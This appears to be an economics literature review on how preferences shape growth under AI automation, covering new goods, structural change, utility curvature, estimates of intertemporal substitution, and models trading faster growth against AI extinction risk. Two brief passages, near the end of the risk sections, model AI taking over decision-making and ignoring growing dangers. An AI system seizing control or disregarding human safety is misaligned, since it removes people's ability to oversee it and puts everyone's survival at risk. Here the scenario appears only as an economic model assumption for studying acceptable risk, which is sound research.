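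In that example, utility is log x₁ + x₂, and good 2 becomes available only when AI automates all production. GDP then grows 30% a year for 14 years, and people put all the extra output into good 2. After that, productivity in good 1 doubles every year while productivity in good 2 stops improving. By then good 1 makes up only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows 1.5% a year. Without good 2, it would grow 100% a year.

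Jess Riedel objected that the slowdown requires neither a new good nor automation. It would also occur if good 2 had always been available but people had not wanted any until they had enough of good 1. Riedel therefore considers the past a reasonable guide to how AI will affect measured growth. Riedel is right about the mathematics, but new goods still make forecasting harder, because there are no data on how much people will spend on goods that don't exist yet.

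### An economy in which every good becomes free

Measured growth can stay constant even if the quantity of every good eventually becomes infinite. Trammell shows this with an endless range of goods, numbered n, each of which can provide at most one unit of utility:

utility from good n = 1 − e^(−x_n).

At time t, a unit of good n costs n − t dollars, and once t reaches n the good is free. Good 30, for example, becomes free in year 30. Each person spends a total of $0.25 a year.

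1. People consume unlimited amounts of every good that is already free. These goods give them t units of utility.

2. Let i be the number of years until a good becomes free. People divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each good gives the same utility. This means consuming −log i units of each good that will be free within a year and none of the goods that will be free later.

3. The share of spending on a good is −4 × i × log i, and its quantity grows at a rate of −1/(i × log i).

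4. Multiplying these gives 4, whatever i is. Adding up over all goods with i between 0 and 1 gives a growth rate of 4, or 400% a year.

A good that is a tenth of a year from becoming free grows at 434% a year. When it is a hundredth of a year away, it grows at 2,171% a year, but people spend only a fifth as much on it. The fall in its share of spending exactly offsets its faster growth, so utility rises by one unit every year.

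Growth is 400% because one unit of goods becomes free each year. If only 0.005 units became free each year, GDP would grow 2%, roughly the historical rate in rich countries. AI could therefore still raise measured growth in this economy by making goods free sooner. If goods became free ten times as fast, GDP would grow ten times as fast.

Trammell uses books as a real-world comparison. Anyone can get as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books instead. Trammell tentatively suggests that a similar process helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

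### Better paths can have slower measured growth

A path can therefore be optimal and transform people's lives without explosive GDP growth. Anyone who forecasts 30% growth has to make two separate assumptions about preferences: that people would save enough to expand production, and that they would spend their income on goods whose quantities are growing fast.

Trammell gives a reason why greater variety might slow measured growth. If a fixed number of researchers can improve one good by 5% a year but spread their effort over n goods, each good improves by only 5/n% a year. People prefer the path with more goods, but GDP grows more slowly on it.

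Many growth models use this mechanism to explain why growth has not accelerated as the population has risen. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) tests it by considering a permanent cut in the variety of goods to early modern levels. Under standard assumptions, the gain would be equivalent to a roughly 100-fold increase in the level of consumption, which suggests that the mechanism is not the main explanation. Trammell points out that such models usually treat goods as close substitutes, so people lose little when variety falls. If goods are as different as food and music, variety is worth more, and slower growth can be worth accepting to get it.

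Some historical evidence suggests that technology can transform people's lives without raising measured growth. A participant in *The Great Inflection*, an Asterisk debate about AI and explosive growth, notes that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each radically changed everyday life while US growth stayed near 2% a year.

### The Euler equation with many goods

The reasoning behind the Euler equation also holds when there are many goods. Let V(E) be the most utility a person can get at a given date by spending E dollars on the goods available then. If the person cannot gain by moving a dollar between two dates, the value of an extra dollar, V′(E), must fall at the rate r − ρ. This can happen whether or not measured consumption is growing quickly.

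Trammell and Jones use this result to measure living standards without calculating real consumption. When people accept higher pay for more dangerous jobs, they reveal the value of a statistical life (VSL), which equals the utility of the rest of their life divided by the value of an extra dollar. It follows that

growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − r.

In the United States, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew 6% a year between 1940 and 2024. With a rate of time preference (ρ) of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, this implies that lifetime utility grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold. With 2% annual consumption growth, a bounded utility function gives only a doubling. We would expect this gap if new and better goods had raised the upper limit on utility.

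The estimate is fragile, however. It implies that lifetime utility has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980. Trammell and Jones also report that lifetime utility has more than halved since 1940 if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills.

### New goods give people a reason to save

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only good is horses. Its economists would find that utility approaches a limit as people get more horses. But a middle-class person today may well be better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else.

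Trammell represents this by adding the range of available goods, N, to the utility function. All goods have the same price, so a person who consumes c in total consumes c/N of each. If utility from each good has a constant curvature η above 1, the upper limit on total utility is N/(η − 1), which rises as people invent more goods. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to (c/N)^(−η). It depends on consumption per good, so it falls only if consumption grows faster than variety. The Euler equation becomes

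consumption growth = (r − ρ)/η + growth of N.

The next table applies this to Korinek and Suh's automated economy, with the range of goods growing 3% a year regardless of how much people save.

| Curvature (η) | Growth, fixed range of goods | Share of output saved | Growth, range growing 3% a year | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 56% | 21% | 62% |
| 4 | 9% | 38% | 12% | 44% |
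| 10 | 3.6% | 27% | 6.6% | 33% |

New goods make the most difference when curvature is high. At η = 10, they nearly double the growth rate that people would choose. They matter much less for whether growth passes 30% a year, which requires η to be about 1.3 or lower, compared with 1.2 when there is only one good.

Only some new goods raise the limit on utility. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not, because two ordinary loaves would serve people just as well. Many standard models of variety, including Paul Romer's 1990 model, treat goods as substitutes, so a large enough quantity of the old goods can always make up for the absence of new ones. In Trammell's version, even a very large quantity of the old goods cannot make up for that absence.

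New goods also affect estimates of curvature. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, ρ is 1% and consumption grows 2% a year. The ordinary Euler equation gives η = 2. If half of that growth comes from greater variety, consumption per good grows only 1%, and η is 4. This would help explain why people appear more averse to risk than to unequal consumption over time. According to the abstract of a paper by Trammell, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, saving can therefore stay high even though the value of extra consumption falls steeply at any given time.

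Variety can therefore raise saving while lowering measured growth. For example, a household may save more because it expects to buy string quartet performances later, a good whose quantity grows 1% a year.

### Would demand hold growth back?

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, thinks preferences make such growth very unlikely. Vollrath put the probability of explosive growth in world output at about 0%, even if AI could replace people in every task, but put the probability of explosive growth in productivity at roughly 20%.

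Vollrath argues that people want some of everything. If productivity grows 100% a year for one product and 0% for another, people soon have all they want of the first and spend their extra income on the second, so overall growth falls towards 0%. In general, the product with the slowest productivity growth eventually determines the growth rate, and this happens sooner if the other products improve faster. As refrigerators became easier to make, people spent more on holidays, surgery and education instead of buying ten refrigerators each.

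Vollrath also expects people to respond to higher productivity by working less and holding less capital. When asked about an economy run entirely by machines, Vollrath replied by asking how many robot servants one family could use.

Davidson responded that average world income is about a sixth of the US average, and that some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the US average. Raising everyone to those levels would increase world output 60- to 6,000-fold, which would take 16 to 33 years at 30% growth. Countries might also keep buying more military equipment as it got cheaper, and people might build huge numbers of robots to do medical research.

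Vollrath accepted that unequal incomes weaken the argument and that people may always want more health. Vollrath found rich people's spending a less persuasive objection, because they tend to buy labor-intensive things such as hand-made suits. Vollrath also thought it possible that productivity could rise 100-fold or 1,000-fold before demand stopped its growth.

The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Slow-growing products determine the growth rate in the long run, but explosive growth could last for decades first. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth before 2100 at about 30%, but warns that the figure might have been 15% or 60% on a different day.

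Vollrath's prediction that people will increasingly want traditional, hand-made products raises a related problem. If people want some goods to come from humans, no machine can fully replace the workers who make them. Erdil and Besiroglu's arithmetic for tasks that only people can do also applies to such goods. Suppose human-made goods start at a share f of spending, machines then provide unlimited amounts of everything else, and every worker moves into making human-made goods. Output can rise at most by a factor of

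f^(−1/(1−z)),

where z is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace human-made goods with machine-made ones. If z is zero, they want the two in fixed proportions. The formula applies when z is below 1, and the table gives the resulting increase in output.

| Starting share of human-made goods | z = 0 | z = 1/3 | z = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold |
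| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |

At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach the lowest of these limits after about five years and the highest after 23. From then on, output could grow only as fast as the production of human-made goods. If z were 1 or more, there would be no limit.

### Trammell's forecast

In August 2026, Trammell estimated that if machines could do everything, the economy's highest growth rate would be between 10 and a trillion times today's rate (25th to 75th percentile).

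The central case in that range is an AK economy with a constant saving rate, in which robots reproduce as fast as is physically possible. Trammell notes that an octopus can have 250,000 offspring in a year and sees no reason why machines should be slower. Reproduction at that pace would give a growth rate about a million to ten million times today's. This case assumes that people keep saving, as they would with constant curvature. A separate argument is that machines working 100 times faster than people could fit the next thousand years of inventions into ten years.

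The lower end of the range reflects uncertainty about preferences and institutions. Regulation could slow growth for two or three decades. After 25 years of 30% annual growth, output would be about 700 times as high. Trammell considers this a larger gap, in a sense, than the one between a middle-class life and subsistence, and has no idea how much people that rich would want greater variety rather than larger quantities. Non-homothetic preferences could also speed up growth if people shifted their spending to goods made by machines that reproduce more quickly.

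Trammell gives a further one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply stops growth before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, fast transport routes, aspects of government and the human touch. Together with the range above, this gives a one-in-two chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate, or around 20% to 30% a year. Trammell's median forecast is therefore at or below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

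### What past changes in spending show

As countries get richer, people spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on services, a shift economists call structural change. Growth has stayed fairly steady during this shift, so models have to allow spending shares to change while growth stays constant.

*Beyond Balanced Growth* (Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie, 2001) assumes that people need a minimum amount of food and get some services without paying, for example by looking after themselves at home. As people get richer, the food minimum matters less and they buy more services. Overall growth is constant only if the food minimum is worth exactly as much as the free services. The two then cancel out, and total spending grows as it would with isoelastic utility. If the food minimum is worth more, growth starts low and rises, as with Stone-Geary utility.

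This is a knife-edge condition because it links people's needs to the relative prices of food and services, and nothing makes the two match. It also requires relative prices to stay constant, which AI is likely to prevent by making some products cheaper much faster than others.

Boppart (2014), in *Structural Change and the Kaldor Facts in a Growth Model With Relative Price Effects and Non-Gorman Preferences*, allows relative prices to change. The share of spending on goods, as opposed to services, is

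β × (P_G/P_S)^γ × (E/P_S)^(−ε),

where P_G and P_S are the prices of goods and services, E is total spending, and β, γ and ε are constants. When ε is above zero, richer people spend a smaller share on goods. Using US household data, Boppart finds that rising incomes and the falling relative price of goods contributed about equally to the shift towards services.

In this model, the value of an extra dollar still has a constant curvature with respect to total spending, equal to 1 − ε, so constant growth does not require constant curvature in any particular good. But if ε is above zero, the curvature is below 1. With Korinek and Suh's 40% return on capital and constant prices for services, total utility would be infinite whenever ε is 0.1 or more. A model that works well at historical growth rates could then no longer be used to identify a best path.

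Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change With Long-Run Income and Price Effects*, use preferences in which the effect of income on how people divide their spending does not fade as they get richer. They estimate these preferences with household data from the United States and India and postwar data from 39 countries, and find that rising income explains most of the shift of spending and employment between sectors within countries. This favours models in which budgets keep changing at high incomes, although none of the data come from people nearly as rich as those in AI growth projections.

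*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2025) shows that GDP can grow at a steady rate without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of any good. Statisticians compare quantities in adjacent years using the same prices, then link the yearly growth rates. Horii proves that measured growth can stay constant and positive if a constant number of new goods appears each year, each good gets cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people spend only a limited share of their income on very old goods.

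In Horii's model, steady growth arises because people keep moving on to new goods, even if each old good quickly loses its appeal. This weakens the historical argument for constant curvature.

Measured growth can also understate the gain from new goods. Horii suggests asking whether anyone would choose to live 200 years ago with an unlimited budget. If not, no amount of money spent on the goods of that time would make up for lacking the goods invented since.

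Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) model the supply side of this process. Firms improve a technology until they run out of ideas and close, and new firms then discover technologies with more room for improvement. Long-run growth is constant, and its rate depends on market incentives. If AI let firms exhaust each technology faster without finding new ones any sooner, the quantity of existing goods could surge while long-run growth barely changed.

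## Adding a risk of extinction to the choice

All the comparisons so far assume that people survive. Suppose the technology behind fast growth has some chance of killing everyone. People must then weigh extra consumption against the risk of losing all their future consumption. The curvature of their utility function, which determines how much they save, also affects how much risk they would accept.

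### The value of a year of life

Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change how much people want to save, but it does change how they compare living with dying. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets the utility of death to zero and writes the utility of a year of life as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ū + log c when η = 1.

The constant ū has to be large enough to make living better than dying. When η is above 1, it is also the most utility a person can get in a year. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, is then

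v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, based on valuing the life of a 40-year-old, who may live another 40 years, at $10 million. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. With today's consumption set to 1, ū must be 6 when η is 1, 7 when η is 2 and 6.5 when η is 3.

As people get richer, the value of a year of life relative to consumption rises, and it rises faster when the curvature η is higher. Doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 6.7 if η is 1, to 13 if η is 2 and to 25.5 if η is 3.

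### A risk for every year of fast growth

In Jones's first model, using AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and risk happen at once, and survivors consume the same amount forever. People choose how many years' worth of growth to take.

One more year of AI growth adds 10% to consumption but brings a 1% chance of losing a life worth v times consumption. People should therefore continue until v reaches 10.

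- With η = 1, v is 6 + log c, so log c must rise to 4. Consumption increases 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the total chance of extinction is 33%.
- With η = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. This takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk.
- With η = 3, people stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop once v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the one-in-three result is an example of how much risk logarithmic utility can justify, and it disappears with a small change in the inputs.

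Poorer people would accept more risk. If η is 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption, and would choose some growth even at a 2% yearly risk.

### A one-time risk

Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. If they survive, consumption grows 10% a year instead of 2%. Welfare is the discounted utility of everyone alive, and because deaths reduce the number of people, mortality works like extra discounting. A discount rate of 1% net of births and a death rate of 1% give an effective discount rate of 2%.

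With η = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, and the cutoff follows in three steps.

1. Without AI, total utility is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325. The second term is smaller when consumption grows faster.

2. With AI and survival, it is 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.

3. A chance p of extinction is acceptable if (1 − p) × 341.7 is more than 325, which means p must be below 4.9%.

If consumption became infinite immediately, total utility would be 350 and the cutoff would rise only to 7.1%, because people already get 6 of a possible 7 units of utility a year and ordinary growth would eventually give them most of the rest. The table shows Jones's cutoffs, including those for an AI that also halves mortality.

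| Curvature (η) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If η is 1 or less, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses curvature above 1.

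### Longer lives

Halving mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the example above, this lowers the effective discount rate to 1.5%. Total utility with AI is then 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption is worth less and less as people get richer, but each extra year of life adds a full year's utility. Curvature therefore makes little difference to the cutoff once it is 2 or more.

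Greater concern for the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones reduces the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1% to −0.45%. With η at 2 and infinite consumption, people then accept a risk of up to 3.1% if mortality is unchanged, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, they accept up to 91%. In that case the effective discount rate is only 0.05%, so half the utility at stake lies more than about 1,400 years ahead.

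Part of the gain comes from having more people. With a constant birth rate, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also finds that with a fixed number of births per year and no discounting, a planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to double life expectancy. This result still assumes that a doubled population is twice as good, which someone who cares about average welfare would reject.

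### Moving effort from consumption to survival

The rising value of life can slow consumption growth without any AI. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a draft of an article that came out in 2016, starts with a "Russian roulette" model. In each period, research raises consumption by a fixed percentage but has a small chance of killing the people who do it. They continue as long as

percentage gain in consumption > [π / (1 − π)] × v(c),

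where π is the chance of disaster. If η is below 1, and ū is zero, v is constant and research can continue forever. If η is 1 or more, v keeps rising and research eventually stops.

Suppose research raises consumption by 2%, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, and v starts at 6. People then stop the research once consumption has roughly tripled if η = 2, but only after it has risen about a million-fold if η = 1.

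The fuller model adds research on life-saving goods, such as new medicines and safer cars. A 1% rise in life-saving goods per person cuts mortality by β%, and a 1% rise in consumption eventually raises v by (η − 1)%. If η − 1 is larger than β, the value of the lives still to be saved grows faster than consumption, and people move an ever larger share of workers and researchers into saving lives.

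US mortality fell 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007 while health spending rose 4.1%, which suggests that β is at most about 0.3. The shift should therefore happen if η is above about 1.3. Consumption growth, as a share of the rate that was possible, is then

[1 + β(1 + k)] / [1 + (η − 1)(1 + k)],

where k is the percentage by which a 1% larger population eventually raises income per person. If k is 1, β is 0.3 and η is 2, people choose 53% of the possible rate, or about 1.1% growth where 2% was available. If η is 3, they choose 0.6%.

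GDP still grows at the full rate, because life-saving goods count as output and come to make up almost all of it. An economy could therefore grow fast while people choose slow growth in everything except safety and health.

Jones finds a shift of this kind in research spending. Health's share of US research and development rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. However, health research may have followed health spending, which could have risen for other reasons.

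### Paying for safety

People may also be able to reduce the risk instead of accepting or refusing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, notes that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. In the model, spending at least 1% is justified in most scenarios, even if no value is placed on future generations. For comparison, Jones's March 2025 draft estimates that the United States in effect gave up 4% of GDP to address a Covid mortality risk of about 0.3%.

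Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner get much larger figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. With logarithmic utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, this delays each level of consumption by about seven years.

They also calculate the highest extinction risk the planner would accept if nothing could reduce it. For the same discount and growth rates, this cutoff is 45% when η is 1 and only 0.28% when η is 1.5. Lowering the discount rate to 0.2% raises the first cutoff to 88% but reduces the second to 0.08%, because a more patient planner gains more from endless growth only if utility has no upper limit.

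The 0.28% figure depends heavily on the assumed value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero when consumption falls to one unit, instead of choosing ū to match an observed value of life. Their results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000 units, which makes a year of life worth roughly 430 times yearly consumption when η is 1.5, and 47,000 times when η is 2. With Jones's value of 6 and their other assumptions, the cutoff at η = 1.5 would be 16%. Their willingness to pay under logarithmic utility would fall only from 87.5% to 80%.

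They also consider later extinction. With η at 1.5, the planner would accept 30% growth followed by certain extinction only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over decision-making. With η at 1, 42 years would be enough.

### Does faster growth increase the total risk?

These calculations assume that people are safe if they reject the new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping growth can also be dangerous, because people would live indefinitely with the risks of existing technology, such as nuclear weapons.

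In their model, people can reduce risk by consuming less than technology allows. The simulation sets the yearly risk of extinction proportional to A × x², where A is the most people could consume and x is the share of A they do consume. Better technology raises the risk if x stays the same. But if people keep consumption constant and put all the gains from better technology into safety, the risk falls.

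While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than safety, so x stays at 1 and risk rises. As they get richer, they start to sacrifice consumption for safety, and risk falls. The paper calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that some harms rise and then fall as countries develop.

With η at 1.5 and technology improving 2% a year, consumption eventually grows 0.8% a year and the risk falls 0.4% a year. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of risk.

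Long-run survival is possible in this model only if η is above 1. At lower curvatures, people keep wanting more consumption, and the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough for its sum over all future years to be finite. High curvature makes people reluctant to gamble on AI, but it also eventually makes a growing economy safe.

This argument applies less well if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. If a new AI system carries a one-time risk, as in Jones's second model, building it sooner doesn't reduce that risk. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. Above that rate, faster growth increases the total risk.

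The Kuznets curve also requires people to be able to choose safety when they want it. Growiec and Prettner examine the case where AI has taken control and doesn't respond to growing dangers. If the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with η = 1.5 would accept the technology only if consumption's effect on the risk were almost zero.

### Separating risk aversion from saving

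In all of these models, a single parameter, η, measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, which determines saving. It also measures how much they dislike gambles and, when a path spans generations, how much a planner cares about inequality between earlier and later people. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it isn't obvious how someone's willingness to let consumption vary over time relates to their caution about extinction.

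Recursive preferences, which the economists Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil developed around 1990, separate saving from risk by using η only for time and a second parameter, γ, for risk. Let V be the constant level of consumption that a person would find as good as the path they face. Calculating V takes two steps.

1. They replace next year's uncertain V with a certain amount M that they like equally well:

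M = (average of V^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)).

2. They combine M with this year's consumption, giving the future a weight w:

V = [(1 − w) × c^(1−η) + w × M^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)).

If V is equally likely to be 1 or 4 next year, M is 1.6 when γ is 2 and 1.2 when γ is 5. When nothing is uncertain, γ has no effect, so the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's economy depends on η and not on how cautious people are. If γ equals η, the formula gives the same choices as ordinary discounted utility.

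Jones's one-time gamble can be redone with these preferences. When η is 2, the path with 2% growth is as good as constant consumption at twice today's level, and the path with 10% growth is as good as constant consumption at six times today's level. People therefore choose between a certain doubling of consumption and a gamble that gives them either six times today's consumption or extinction, and their choice depends on γ.

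Adding extinction to the choice also requires assigning it a consumption level. If that level is zero and γ is 1 or more, even a tiny chance of extinction is as bad as certain extinction. The next table instead uses a very low positive level, chosen for each γ to keep the value of a year of life at 6 times consumption. The second column shows the growth people would choose in Korinek and Suh's economy, and the columns after it show the extinction risk they would accept to raise growth from 2% to 10%.

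| Curvature over time (η) | Growth chosen | Risk accepted, γ = 1 | Risk accepted, γ = 2 | Risk accepted, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 14% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 9% | 4.1% | 1.9% |

When γ is 2, the acceptable risk varies little, from 5.2% for people who would choose 36% growth to 4.1% for people who would choose 12%. People can therefore be willing to save almost everything for explosive growth and still refuse to accept a 6% chance of extinction for faster growth. Jones's results, in which the two attitudes move together, are on the diagonal.

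Recursive preferences leave the third role of η unresolved. People's saving for their own old age shows how they compare their own consumption at different dates. It does not determine a planner's ethical choices about how much to favour poorer people today over richer people a century from now, or about whether a larger population is better.

Extinction may also be worse than the sum of individual deaths. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. People who consider extinction worse would accept less risk than any of the cutoffs above. However, Jones told Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, that entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, so the people who decide may accept more.

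## Choosing realistic values for the preference parameters

Each check so far gives a condition on η or ρ. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, people choose growth above 30% a year only if η is about 1.2 or lower, and Jones's cutoffs for extinction risk depend heavily on whether η is near 1 or near 2. Economists have estimated η from saving decisions, happiness surveys and expert judgement, and their estimates range from about 0.5 to 10 or more.

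### Estimates from saving decisions

According to the Euler equation, a one-percentage-point rise in the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate raises consumption growth by 1/η points. Since 1/η is the EIS, researchers can estimate it as the slope from a regression of consumption growth on the real interest rate.

Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, estimated the EIS from data on total US consumption in the twentieth century. Surprises can move interest rates and consumption at the same time, so Hall used only the predictable part of the interest rate. Consumption growth hardly responded to it. Hall concluded that the EIS is unlikely to be much above 0.1 and may be zero, which means η is unlikely to be much below 10.

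Random errors in the explanatory variable pull a regression slope towards zero, so if economists measure expected interest rates badly, this method makes the EIS look too low and η too high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, reverse the regression by regressing real interest rates on growth forecasts for 89 countries, so the slope is an estimate of η itself. Their estimates range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53. Errors in the growth forecasts would instead make these estimates of η too low.

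The direction of the regression matters a lot in Chow and colleagues' own results. In a regression with two variables, the slope in one direction times the slope in the other equals R², the share of the variation the regression explains. With yields on inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues find slopes of 0.60 and 0.65 and an R² of 0.21 to 0.27. Swapping the variables would give an EIS of 0.3 to 0.45, which implies an η of 2 to 3. When they compare changes between consecutive surveys instead, R² is at most 0.06, and swapping the variables gives an η of 8 or more. They put little weight on the exact value and use the regressions mainly to show that interest rates and expected growth rise together.

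Total consumption also includes people without savings or access to credit, who spend their income whatever the interest rate is. *Limited Asset Market Participation and the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (Vissing-Jørgensen, 2002) used a US survey of household spending to separate households that own financial assets from those that do not. It estimated an EIS of about 0.3 to 0.4 for shareholders, 0.8 to 1 for bondholders, and much lower for everyone else. The estimates for asset owners correspond to an η between 1 and 3.3, and are more relevant to AI growth models because most investment would come from these households.

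Everyone in a country faces the same market interest rate, so the rate varies only over time, and its effect is hard to separate from those of other things changing at the same time. Gruber (2013), in *A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, instead used differences in the tax rates people pay on income from savings, which give households different after-tax returns in the same year. He estimated an EIS of about 2, or an η of 0.5. But tax rates depend on income, so the reliability of this estimate depends on how well the effect of the tax rate was separated from the effect of income.

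*Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2020) uses sharper variation in interest rates. In the UK, the mortgage rate jumps when the loan exceeds certain percentages of the house's value, and the higher rate applies to the whole loan. Suppose the rate on a £200,000 house is 3% for loans of up to 75% of its value and 3.3% above that. A loan of £150,000 costs £4,500 a year in interest and a loan of £151,000 costs £4,983, so the last £1,000 costs £483 a year, an interest rate of 48%. People willing to move consumption between years should borrow slightly less to stay under the threshold.

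Many mortgage borrowers bunch just below the loan-to-value thresholds at which interest rates jump. But the incentive to do so is so strong that even this much bunching implies an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of only about 0.1. Best and colleagues find that this estimate varies little between groups of borrowers and holds up when they allow for uncertainty, present bias and borrowing limits. The estimate describes how borrowers trade off consumption over the few years until they next remortgage. People who own a lot of capital and plan decades ahead may behave differently.

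Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates of the EIS from 169 published studies. Researchers tend not to report estimates that are negative, which make no sense in theory, or statistically insignificant. As a result, among imprecise studies, only the large estimates get published. Havranek measured how the estimates rise with their margin of error and used this to calculate what a study without error would find. Selective reporting raised the average by about 0.5. After the correction, the average EIS is zero for studies of national data and 0.3 to 0.4 for studies of households that own assets. Havranek concluded that an EIS above 0.8, which means an η below 1.25, is inconsistent with most of the evidence.

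On that reading, explosive growth in Korinek and Suh's economy needs preferences at the edge of what the data allow, while their choice of η = 2 slightly favours growth. However, Chow and colleagues point out that economists who study asset prices typically set the EIS above 1, whereas macroeconomists often set it below 1. The two groups choose values that help their models fit different facts.

### Estimates from happiness surveys and experts

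*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) estimates η from six surveys that asked people in more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 how happy or satisfied they were. If happiness rises by the same amount every time income doubles, η is 1. The paper's estimate is 1.26 overall and between 1.19 and 1.34 in each survey, which means that the happiness gained from extra income falls slightly faster than this as income rises.

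The surveys agree closely, but the method requires a one-point rise in reported happiness to mean the same everywhere on the scale. Layard and colleagues tested this, and their estimate of η fell only to 1.24. People may also judge their income against their neighbours' incomes, which is harder to rule out. If they do, general growth raises happiness less than a comparison of rich and poor suggests. The surveys also compare different people in the same period, so they identify the η in saving decisions only if the same utility function applies to comparisons between people and to choices over time.

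Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed about 200 experts on how governments should discount the benefits of long-term projects. Answers for η ranged from 0 to 5, with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.35. For ρ, the median was 0.5% a year, the mean was 1.1%, and the most common answer was zero, which Ramsey preferred on ethical grounds. The experts were advising on economies that grow at about 2% a year, and most of them did not recommend the discount rate implied by their own answers for η, ρ and growth.

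The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula, with their 40% return on capital and their ρ of 4%, to each estimate.

| Evidence | EIS | Curvature (η) | Growth people would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, US total consumption | 0.1 or less | 10 or more | 3.6% or less |
| Best and colleagues, UK mortgages | 0.1 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Havranek, asset owners, corrected | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2.5 to 3.3 | 11% to 14% |
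| Vissing-Jørgensen, bond owners | 0.8 to 1 | 1 to 1.25 | 29% to 36% |
| Layard and colleagues, happiness | 0.8 | 1.26 | 29% |
| Drupp and colleagues, median expert | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| Chow and colleagues, interest rates | 1.9 | 0.53 | No best path |
| Gruber, tax rates | 2 | 0.5 | No best path |

ρ is harder to estimate from saving decisions than η is. In a regression of consumption growth on interest rates, ρ affects only the constant term, which also depends on how much people save as a precaution against losing income. ρ has little effect on the growth people choose when capital returns 40% a year, but it matters much more for decisions about extinction risk, as Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs showed.

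Any pair of values for ρ and η should also fit today's interest rates. With 2% growth, the relation r = ρ + η × g gives a real interest rate of 2.5% for the experts' medians and 8% for Korinek and Suh's values. With an η of 10 and the experts' ρ, it gives 20.5%. Real rates on safe bonds are about 3%, and economists call this mismatch the risk-free rate puzzle.

Uncertainty can close the gap. According to Chow and colleagues, if consumption growth is uncertain and follows a bell curve, the formula becomes

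r = ρ + η × g − η² × variance / 2.

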